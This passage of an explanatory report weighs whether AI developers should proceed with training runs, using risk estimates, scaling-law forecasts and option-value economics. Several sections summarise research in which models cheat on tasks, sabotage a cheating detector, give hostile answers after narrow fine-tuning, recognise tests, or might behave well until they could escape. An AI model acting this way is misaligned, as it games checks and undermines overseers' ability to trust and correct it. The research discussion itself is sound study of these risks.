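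Bethe (1946) gave a separate argument based on stars. An atomic bomb heated the surrounding air or water to around a million degrees, while the centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million. The elements in air and water are also common in stars, and if they fused easily at such temperatures, the stars would have used them up. Bethe concluded that existing bombs were safe by enormous margins, but that any improved bomb would need a new calculation before it was tested.

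On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15, about two and a half times the middle of that range. (Newspaper reports from that April, cited in the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*, gave 4 to 6 megatons as the expected yield and about 14 as the actual one.) Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died. Ord and colleagues explain that the designers understood the underlying physics, but their model of the reactions omitted one ingredient, lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy.

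Both calculations came from capable physicists who knew that the stakes were high. The ignition calculation only had to show that a quantity stayed below a limit, and it did so even when the physicists exaggerated every danger. The designers of Castle Bravo were predicting the yield itself, so leaving out a reaction made their answer wrong. An omission could have ruined the ignition calculation too, and the 1946 report left open the possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way. Bethe's comparison with the stars helped because it did not depend on listing every reaction. A developer who wants similar confidence about an AI system needs a limit that the system would stay below even on pessimistic assumptions, and nobody has found one for a system's motives.

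A well-known story attributes a much more exact estimate to the physicists. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb programme. *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, in Nautilus, repeats her account that Compton would let the project proceed only if the chance of catastrophe was below three in a million. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, a ninth as large.

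The calculation behind either number is missing. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no probability in the 1946 report and nothing from which to derive one. Bethe told him through an intermediary that Compton had made up the three in a million figure "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Decades earlier, Bethe had said that Buck "completely misunderstood" Compton. But Compton apparently never corrected her, and Kent infers that he probably did give her the figure. It may therefore be the risk Compton was willing to accept rather than an estimate of the risk he faced. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three in a million chance of killing everyone amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

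Kent found that one team assessing the Brookhaven collider had misread its own numbers. The team calculated that ten years of collisions had at most a two in 100 million chance of destroying the Earth, and wrote that the collider would therefore be safe to run for 500 million years. Over that time, the team's limit would allow a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. Kent wanted people to agree on an acceptable risk well before any experiment. In the running example, the developer would commit to the 9.1% threshold before seeing an estimate of *p*, when there is less temptation to change the threshold.

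### How far estimates of AI catastrophe differ

There is no standard way to calculate the odds of an AI catastrophe, so most published figures are judgements. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together specialists and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on short-range questions, and rewarded them for persuading one another. After months of discussion, the median AI specialist still gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

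Researchers who build AI have given higher figures. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked more than 2,500 people who had published in leading AI venues about existential risk from AI. The median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the exact question, and the mean was above 10%.

These estimates concern AI in general over decades, so a developer could not simply use one as the *p* of a single project. Using them in the running example still shows how much the disagreement matters. Going ahead would be worth +96 at the superforecasters' median and +67 at the specialists'. It would be worth +45 at one of the survey's two medians and −10 at the other, so the wording of a question would be enough to change the decision.

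The choice between median and mean also matters. A developer who considers every respondent equally likely to be right should use the mean, because expected value falls in proportion to *p*. If the mean were above 10%, that developer would not go ahead, even if more than half of the respondents had given figures low enough to make going ahead worthwhile.

### From odds to a budget

A developer may be unable to build part of a system, but can spend a little more or less on making it safe. Jones, an economist at Stanford, works out how much a society should spend. In his model people face a single risk of extinction at the end of a period of about ten years, and they can give up some consumption beforehand to lower it. They should keep spending until the next dollar would be worth as much to them as consumption. At that point

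*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

where *s* is the share of GDP that goes to reducing the risk. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is that of an average American's remaining years, which US agencies put at about $10 million, or 180 times a year's consumption per person. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

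Those are cautious inputs. In his main scenario, Jones assumes that unlimited spending could remove half the risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best level of spending then depends on the initial risk as follows.

| Risk of extinction without spending | Best share of GDP to spend each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
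| 1% | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |

For comparison, Jones estimates that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. His figures exclude the value of future generations. Including as many future people as are alive now, each with a full lifetime, would raise the 15.8% to 29.5%.

Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones ran ten million simulations, varying the risk from 0% to 2% and most of the other quantities over wide ranges. The best level of safety spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mainly because the risk was very small or the spending achieved too little. If safety spending were only a fifth as effective as in the main scenario, even a 1% risk would not justify any. The budget therefore depends on uncertain estimates of both the risk and the effectiveness of spending,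 and surveys of AI catastrophe provide only estimates of the risk.

Jones assumes that someone will develop AI. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also consider not developing it. They ask what a planner acting for all of humanity would want if AI that outperformed people at every economically valuable task brought very fast growth and some risk of extinction. The planner would give up a great deal to lower the risk, and might prefer not to develop such AI at all if some risk could not be eliminated. That result can reverse if there is no upper limit to how good life can be at any moment, because the gains from growth could then outweigh the chance of losing everything. The two economists are in effect disputing the +100 in the running example, and a large enough gain would raise the break-even probability well above 9.1%.

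### Developers who change the odds

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks this framing leaves out the most important factor, which is what developers do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see its internal workings, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small.

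Suppose the developer in the running example could spend 20 on safety work before going ahead. The expected value would become 80 − 1,100*p*, and the break-even probability would drop to about 7.3%. If the work cut *p* from 10% to 5%, the project's value would rise from −10 to +25. A handicapper can accept this arithmetic and still ask how anyone knows that *p* is now 5%. If the work had only cut it to 8%, the project would be worth −8 and the developer should still refuse. Amodei's position requires such an estimate, since he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

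His objection is strongest when effort can change *p*. If the danger is already fixed, as in Carlsmith's supervolcano example, careful work could make a developer more confident without reducing the danger.

The people who did the safety work usually know the most about it, and they tend to want the project to go ahead. Kent asked for assessors with no stake in the experiment. Amodei's proposal would partly meet that request by having outside evaluators work within AI companies with the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic has begun to host some.

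## How well can the result of a training run be predicted?

Evaluators can examine a model only once it exists, so a developer deciding whether to start a training run has to forecast the result. Developers can predict quite precisely how well a model will predict text. Their forecasts of what it will be able to do are rougher, and nobody has a reliable way to tell before training whether it will deceive people or break rules.

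### Prediction loss

Language models process text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *Prediction loss* measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it did not see during training, so lower is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. If a model gave three such tokens probabilities of 50%, 90% and 10%, they would score 0.69, 0.11 and 2.30, for an average loss of 1.03. *Perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Here it is 2.8, which means the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

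Loss falls in a regular way as developers use more *compute*, the total amount of calculation in a training run. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) described the pattern in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A *scaling law* often takes the form

*L* = *c* + *aC*⁻ᵇ

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute, and *c* is a floor that no amount of compute gets below. Developers find *a*, *b* and *c* by fitting the curve to small runs.

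Suppose that runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute end at losses of 1.500, 1.294 and 1.131. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.206 and the second lowered it by 0.163, which is 79% as much. If each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by 79% as much as the one before, a run with a million units, 10,000 times the largest so far, should end at about 0.76. Extrapolating this far magnifies small errors. If the third run had ended at 1.136 instead of 1.131, the forecast would be about 0.04 higher. Fitting a curve to many small runs reduces this error.

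According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss using only models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the run began, without looking at any partial results. GPT-4's loss on a sample of the company's own code was very close to the forecast.

The forecast worked because GPT-4 followed the same recipe as the small models. When developers find a better recipe, they have to fit a new curve. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), for example, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Their Chinchilla model outperformed a model four times its size trained with the same compute.

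Loss is much harder to forecast years ahead than for a single run, because training recipes change. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 OpenAI models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Over the nine months after February, the old trend would have implied a fall of about 0.017, while the new trend implies 0.117. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the faster fall comes from the way OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

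### Specific abilities

A developer that knows a model's future loss still has to work out what the model will be able to do. Loss is closely related to average ability. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared about 30 public models and found that their average test scores rose almost linearly with how well they compressed text, which amounts to predicting it. But as with time horizons, a developer can't infer much from an average about when a model will acquire a particular dangerous skill.

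In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On one set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), then improved sharply.

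Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring. For example, a ten-digit answer might earn a mark only if every digit is right. As the chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the chance of a mark rises from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its progress looked smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the apparent cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, occurred under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

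This reply is of only limited help to a forecaster, because many dangerous tasks give no partial credit either. For example, a cyberattack might need 50 steps in a row to succeed, with no retries. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete the attack in about 8% of attempts, and one with a 99% success rate per step would complete it in about 61%. A forecaster who tracks the success rate per step can anticipate the danger only by predicting that rate to within a few percentage points.

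The scoring doesn't explain every jump, however. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng et al., 2024) reports tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, even with scoring that gave partial credit. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace et al., 2024) describes a way to predict some of these jumps. If a developer trains small models directly on a task, the ability appears earlier, and the developer can use the shift to estimate when it will appear in models without that extra training. In the paper's tests, this method predicted abilities that would emerge with up to four times as much compute, a much shorter range than the factor of 10,000 in OpenAI's loss forecast.

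Forecasts for individual tasks remain unreliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed published results and found that performance followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models with at most 1/1,000 of its compute. But on a task that asked whether a bet had been worth taking, regardless of how it turned out, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

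The best models' scores on a well-known test are easier to forecast. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared how well six methods would have predicted past results. They then used release dates to predict general ability, and general ability to predict scores on particular tests. They forecast that at the start of 2026 the best systems would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, solved 80.9%.

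Even these forecasts depend on the trend continuing, and the earlier trend changed when reasoning models arrived. These models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that they brought a one-off jump in performance, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of other models. Extrapolating from the older models would have missed both the jump and the faster progress.

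### OpenAI's loss figures and Anthropic's reply

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published loss figures that the company had kept private for years. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposes loss as a basis for safety limits that rival developers could share. In his view, most AI techniques build on the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict a huge body of text, so progress in prediction is what to track. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists his main figures.

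| Loss on OpenAI's own code | What Pachocki links to it | Reading or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Reading |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Reading |
| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics | Reading, with the link to mathematics made afterwards |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities | Forecast |

The differences look small because loss is a logarithm. A model with a loss of 0.99 gives the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, compared with 47% at 0.76 and 51% at 0.68. These percentages don't indicate when a model will start producing new mathematics. Mowshowitz quotes a post by Yudkowsky saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

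Pachocki's forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 therefore extends a pattern that people noticed only in hindsight. It may be right, but "transformative" is vague enough that people could disagree about whether it came true. The date is also uncertain because it depends on how fast loss falls. OpenAI already had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732 in November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the two companies' figures. If loss keeps falling at 0.156 a year, OpenAI will reach 0.70 about two and a half months after that and 0.68 after about four. At the older rate of 0.022 a year, those would take about a year and a half and more than two years.

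Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He published Anthropic's own figures but argued against relying on loss alone.

Each company measures loss on its own code, so the losses can't be compared across companies, as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) also reports. Anthropic's first Claude model, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's scale, while OpenAI's far more capable GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are usually harder to predict. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis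 of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could fix the problem fairly easily by testing every company's models on the same dataset.

Kaplan also objected that loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, a problem that a shared dataset would not solve. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

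| OpenAI model | Prediction loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The Rupture Brief also gives these figures for GPT-4o and o1. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also gives these scores for GPT-4o and o3, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Ranking these models by loss would have put GPT-4.5 first, although o3 scores 12 points higher. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

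Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Reasoning models arrived during that period, but anyone tracking only loss would have concluded that little was happening.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much of a model's performance its loss doesn't capture. He measured the loss of the pretrained versions of 19 open-weight reasoning models, adjusting for differences in tokens. A formula using only loss and release date accounted for 90% of the variation in the reasoning models' scores on the Epoch index. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% as fast as the best open models were improving overall. Loss is therefore informative, but a forecaster who relied on the 2025 relationship between loss and scores would soon underestimate new models.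 Ivanov doesn't know whether the result carries over to the leading companies' unreleased models.

Developers can forecast some of the gains from reinforcement learning. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted S-shaped curves to the early part of training runs and used one to predict the later performance of a run that took 100,000 hours of processor time. They measured performance by success on new problems of the kind used in training. A developer worried about hacking or sabotage also needs to know what the model will learn to do outside those problems.

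### Rare behaviours in a finished model

A model that could do something terrible may never try. To estimate whether it will, a developer can test the model and count the failures, but this works badly for rare behaviour. If a model passes all of 1,000 independent tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean about 3,000 failures in a million uses.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a way to learn more from a small sample. For each test query, they estimated the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour, which can be tiny but not zero. For a particular harmful text, they could calculate this chance from the probabilities the model gives to each token, without needing the model to write the text.

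A larger set of queries will usually contain a worse one. *Extreme-value statistics*, which hydrologists use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records, describes how the worst case grows with the size of the sample. Jones and his co-authors found that if *q* is the elicitation probability of the worst query among *n*, then −ln(−ln *q*) rises roughly linearly with ln *n*. They fitted a line to the worst queries in a small test and extended it to much larger values of *n*.

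Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one in a million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. On a straight line it shrinks by a third again with every tenfold increase in queries:

| Number of queries | Chance that the worst one produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
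| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A developer who had asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

Jones and his co-authors tested the method on behaviours such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals and choosing actions that gain power for the model. It worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had used to make the forecast. For the risk from the worst query, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For power-seeking and similar behaviour, the average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method.

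An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is good for events this rare, but it may not be enough for a decision. If the estimate is 3%, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.3% to 30%, and the running example's break-even probability of 9.1% is well inside that range.

The method also assumes that later queries resemble the test queries. The 1,000-year flood may come from a burst dam, which no one could predict from rainfall records. Similarly, a model might behave well until it saw a real chance to escape. If no test query offered anything like that chance, even the worst queries in the sample would show no sign of the danger. Carlsmith's dangerous inputs, the situations in which an AI could succeed at going rogue, are the hardest for a developer to include in the test.

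### Behaviour before and during training

Jones and his co-authors' method also needs a finished model. A developer deciding whether to start a run wants to know how training will change the model's behaviour, and small differences in training can matter a great deal. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered this by accident (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, sometimes answering that AIs should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

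Reinforcement learning can have similar effects. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. At about the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave more in tests of other bad behaviour. When they asked it to work on a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of this wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated.

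These experiments suggest that developers can watch for a rise in cheating as a possible early sign of other trouble. They also suggest that the result of a run is hard to predict beforehand, because two models trained on the same code or the same cheating could develop very different characters if the instructions around the examples differed.

One approach is to check the training data before the run. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) identified patterns of activity inside small open models that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. Measuring how strongly a dataset would push a model towards a trait predicted which datasets would change the model's character. The method works only for traits that researchers have thought to look for. A company would also need a similar method for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own examples during training.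 Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, according to 机器之心, and Kaplan warns that intensive training can amplify a mistake in the rewards for even one of them.

Kaplan also offers some early evidence that behaviour improves with the size of the pretrained model. Four Claude models went through the same later training, and Anthropic scored them for misaligned behaviour in automated tests, where lower is better. The scores fell steadily from the smallest model to the largest:

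| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

This trend is a weaker basis for predicting the next model than a scaling law would be. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four models to recognise that it was being tested. Scores would fall if models were behaving better, but also if they were getting better at spotting tests. Four data points cannot show which explanation is right, and the two have opposite implications for a developer about to train a larger model.

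Lower loss may also make behaviour harder to check. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Kaplan acknowledges OpenAI's finding that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing any reasoning. A developer that forecasts a large drop in loss should therefore also expect less written reasoning to monitor, though Kaplan expects monitoring models to improve as well, which could offset some of the problem.

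### From forecasts to odds

In the running example, *p* is the chance that a system is unsafe. If a system needs certain abilities to cause a catastrophe, *p* is the chance that it has them multiplied by the chance that it would cause one given that it has them.

Forecasts of loss and ability help estimate the chance that a system will have dangerous abilities. Sometimes that estimate is enough for a developer to decide whether to go ahead without predicting the system's behaviour. If the developer has good reason to think there is at most a 5% chance that a run will produce a dangerously capable model, *p* cannot be above 5%, whatever the model's character. That is below the break-even probability, so going ahead is worth at least +45.

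Suppose instead that the chance of dangerous ability is 80%. Going ahead is then worthwhile only if the chance that a dangerously capable model would cause a catastrophe is below about 11.4%. If reasonable people put that chance anywhere between 2% and 30%, *p* lies between 1.6% and 24%, and the value of going ahead lies between +82 and −164. Better forecasts of ability would not settle whether to go ahead, because even if everyone were certain that the model would be dangerously capable, *p* would still lie between 2% and 30%.

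Before a run, a forecaster can predict loss precisely and ability roughly. They don't know which dangerous skills appear at which loss, and they have no good estimate of what reinforcement learning will add. They also have no tested method for predicting how the model will behave when it could break rules without being caught. A developer can fill some of these gaps during the run by measuring the actual loss after pretraining, before reinforcement learning starts, and by testing for cheating during reinforcement learning. But as models improve, fewer developers will be able to argue that the next one is too weak to be dangerous, and their estimates of *p* will depend more and more on how it is likely to behave.

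## The value of waiting to learn

A developer that cannot predict how a system will behave may be able to postpone its decision. If it learns something in the meantime, it can avoid some of the mistakes it would make by acting on today's estimate. *Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Economists first worked it out for decisions about land and factories.

### Quasi-option value

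Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve a piece of wild land or develop it, when development cannot be undone and nobody yet knows how much people will value the wild land later. An analyst who replaces that unknown value with its average will favor development too readily, because this ignores the owner's option to preserve the land now and decide whether to develop it after learning more. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

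Arrow and Fisher called the benefit that such an analyst misses *quasi-option value*. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the formula, which in simplified notation is

E[max(*B*₀, *B*₁)] − max(E[*B*₀], E[*B*₁])

Here *B*₀ is the later benefit if the land stays wild, *B*₁ is the later benefit if the owner develops it, and E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The owner learns before choosing in the first term and chooses before learning in the second. The difference is never negative, and it does not depend on the owner disliking risk.

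In the running example, a safe system is worth +100 and an unsafe one −1,000. If the chance *p* that the system is unsafe is 10%, a developer that must choose now should not proceed, which is worth 0. If it could find out for certain before choosing, it would proceed in the 90% of cases where the system is safe, which is worth 90 on average. The quasi-option value is therefore 90. At *p* = 5% it is 50, because proceeding without finding out is already worth 45 and finding out first would raise that to 95.

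### Real options and the investment threshold

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) applies similar reasoning to firms. A *real option* is the right, without the obligation, to make an investment later, much as a stock option is the right to buy a share. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, but next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300 after costs. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the firm should wait even though building now is profitable.

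The two literatures count this gain differently. If the firm waited a year and learned nothing, the delayed factory would be worth only $273. Learning the price therefore adds about $114, which is the quasi-option value, while the delay costs $27. Pindyck's value of flexibility, $86, is the gain from learning minus the cost of delay. Fisher argues that the two concepts are equivalent. They share the same logic, but only Pindyck's number directly shows whether to wait.

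If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the first year's profit would be worth more than the chance to avoid a mistake. Bernanke (1980) states the general rule in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that a firm should invest only when deferring would cost more than the information gained is worth.

Prices rarely change just once. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel published a model in 1986 in which a project's value keeps changing by random percentages and the firm can invest at any time. Pindyck shows that the firm should invest when the project's value reaches

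*V*\* = *I* × β/(β − 1)

where

β = ½ − (*r* − δ)/σ² + √{[(*r* − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2*r*/σ²}

*V*\* is the project value at which the firm should invest, and *I* is the cost of investing, which the firm cannot recover. The risk-free interest rate is *r*. The payout rate, δ, is the yearly income from owning the completed project, as a share of its value. The firm forgoes this income while it waits. Volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in the project's value. The number β, which is above 1, is calculated from *r*, δ and σ.

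With *r* and δ both at 4% and volatility at 20%, β is 2 and *V*\* is 2*I*, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. At 40% volatility, β falls to about 1.37 and the project must be worth about 3.7 times its cost. A higher cost of delay lowers the threshold. With volatility at 20% and a payout rate of 8%, the firm should invest when the project is worth 1.4 times its cost.

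As in the model, a positive expected value is not enough to justify an irreversible step with dangerous AI when the developer could learn more first. But these multiples don't apply, because the firm in the model can watch the project's value change, and the most it can lose is *I*. An AI developer may see no sign of a system's true value until it goes ahead, and the loss could be far larger than anything it spent.

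### When waiting pays

Waiting to learn is worthwhile only if the step is irreversible, its outcome is uncertain, information arrives in the meantime, and the choice stays open. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, bases quasi-option value on the first three of these conditions. The fourth is implicit in the idea of an option.

Steps in AI development differ in their *irreversibility*. Nobody can recall an escaped model or one whose weights are on the public internet, but a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. A developer can take a reversible step and undo it if things go badly. Gans (2024), a professor of strategic management at the University of Toronto, therefore recommends making AI adoption easier to reverse. Delay also has irreversible effects, because people who die before AI helps to cure their disease cannot benefit later. According to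 *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the case for caution can also weaken when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

The value of learning depends on how uncertain a developer is about the outcome. A developer who is almost sure that a system is safe, or that it is unsafe, will rarely change their mind after a test.

It is harder to settle whether *information arrives*. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which the owner learns about the land's future value whether or not anyone develops it. An AI developer can learn some things this way, for example when other researchers publish a better method for reading a model's internal workings. But the developer may be unable to learn how a more capable system behaves without building one, and even that may not be enough if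 the system can deceive its testers.

The *choice stays open* only if the developer can still go ahead later and can still refuse. It may be unable to go ahead later if a rival acts first or a temporary ban becomes permanent. A developer that has already promised customers a release date may no longer be able to refuse, in which case it would pay for a test and go ahead whatever the result.

### The running example with a test

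The test in the running example costs 10 in delay, clears 90% of safe systems and wrongly clears 20% of unsafe ones. If the system is safe, testing first is worth 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 on average. If it is unsafe, testing is worth 0.2 × (−1,000) − 10 = −210. Weighting these by their probabilities gives

80(1 − *p*) − 210*p* = 80 − 290*p*

Going ahead untested is worth 100 − 1,100*p*, which equals the value of testing first when *p* is about 2.5%. Testing first is worth nothing when *p* reaches about 27.6%. The developer should therefore go ahead untested below 2.5%, test first between the two thresholds, and not proceed above 27.6%.

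| Chance the system is unsafe | Go ahead untested | Test first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +89 | +77 | Go ahead untested |
| 5% | +45 | +66 | Test first |
| 10% | −10 | +51 | Test first |
| 20% | −120 | +22 | Test first |
| 30% | −230 | −7 | Do not proceed |

The test helps because passing it lowers *p*, for example from 10% to about 2.4%. Testing also lets the developer rely on a much rougher estimate of *p*. People who put *p* anywhere from 3% to 27% would disagree about whether to go ahead without testing, but they would all agree on testing first.

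They would still have to agree on how good the test is. Suppose it clears 90% of unsafe systems, the same share as for safe ones. The result then leaves the probability that a system is unsafe unchanged. Testing is worth 90% of the value of going ahead untested, minus 10 for the delay, or 80 − 990*p*. It is never the best choice, because the developer does better by going ahead at once if the probability is below the break-even point of 9.1%, and by not proceeding if it is above.

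With the other numbers unchanged, the test must wrongly clear fewer than 79% of unsafe systems to be worth running at any value of *p*. A developer would struggle to check even that, because measuring the error rate directly would require systems known to be unsafe and as capable as the one under test. Developers can train weaker models to misbehave and see whether the test catches them, but a more capable model may be better at recognising the test.

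### Waiting or paying for a trial

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares acting at once with waiting to learn, as a landowner can, and with paying to learn, as a developer does when it runs a test. In the model, a firm can adopt AI fully now, wait until next year and then decide, or run a pilot now and decide next year. AI will have improved by then, but by an unknown amount. A firm that adopts now pays the full cost and benefits from only part of the improvement, because it has built its systems around today's models. A firm that waits pays nothing and finds out how good AI has become. A pilot earns nothing, but it builds skills that make later adoption more profitable.

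The pilot is better than waiting if it costs less than the expected extra profit from those skills, counting only the cases where the firm later adopts. In one of Tewari's examples, the average forecast is that AI will improve by 80%, and a firm that adopts now would capture a fifth of the improvement. On a scale where full adoption costs 2, adopting now is worth −0.098, waiting is worth 0.014 and the pilot is worth 0.117. If the firm could capture four fifths of the improvement, adopting now would be worth 0.358 and would be the best option. More uncertainty about progress raises the value of waiting and of the pilot, since both let the firm decide not to adopt if AI improves too little. It doesn't change the value of adopting now, which depends only on average progress.

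Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI, and his model is about companies that buy AI. It is a poor model of catastrophe, most importantly because a company in the model can lose at most what it spends, so a failed pilot costs only the price of the pilot. The company is also indifferent to risk, knows beforehand how much it will learn from a pilot, and can act on only two dates. The main version of the model also leaves out competitors.

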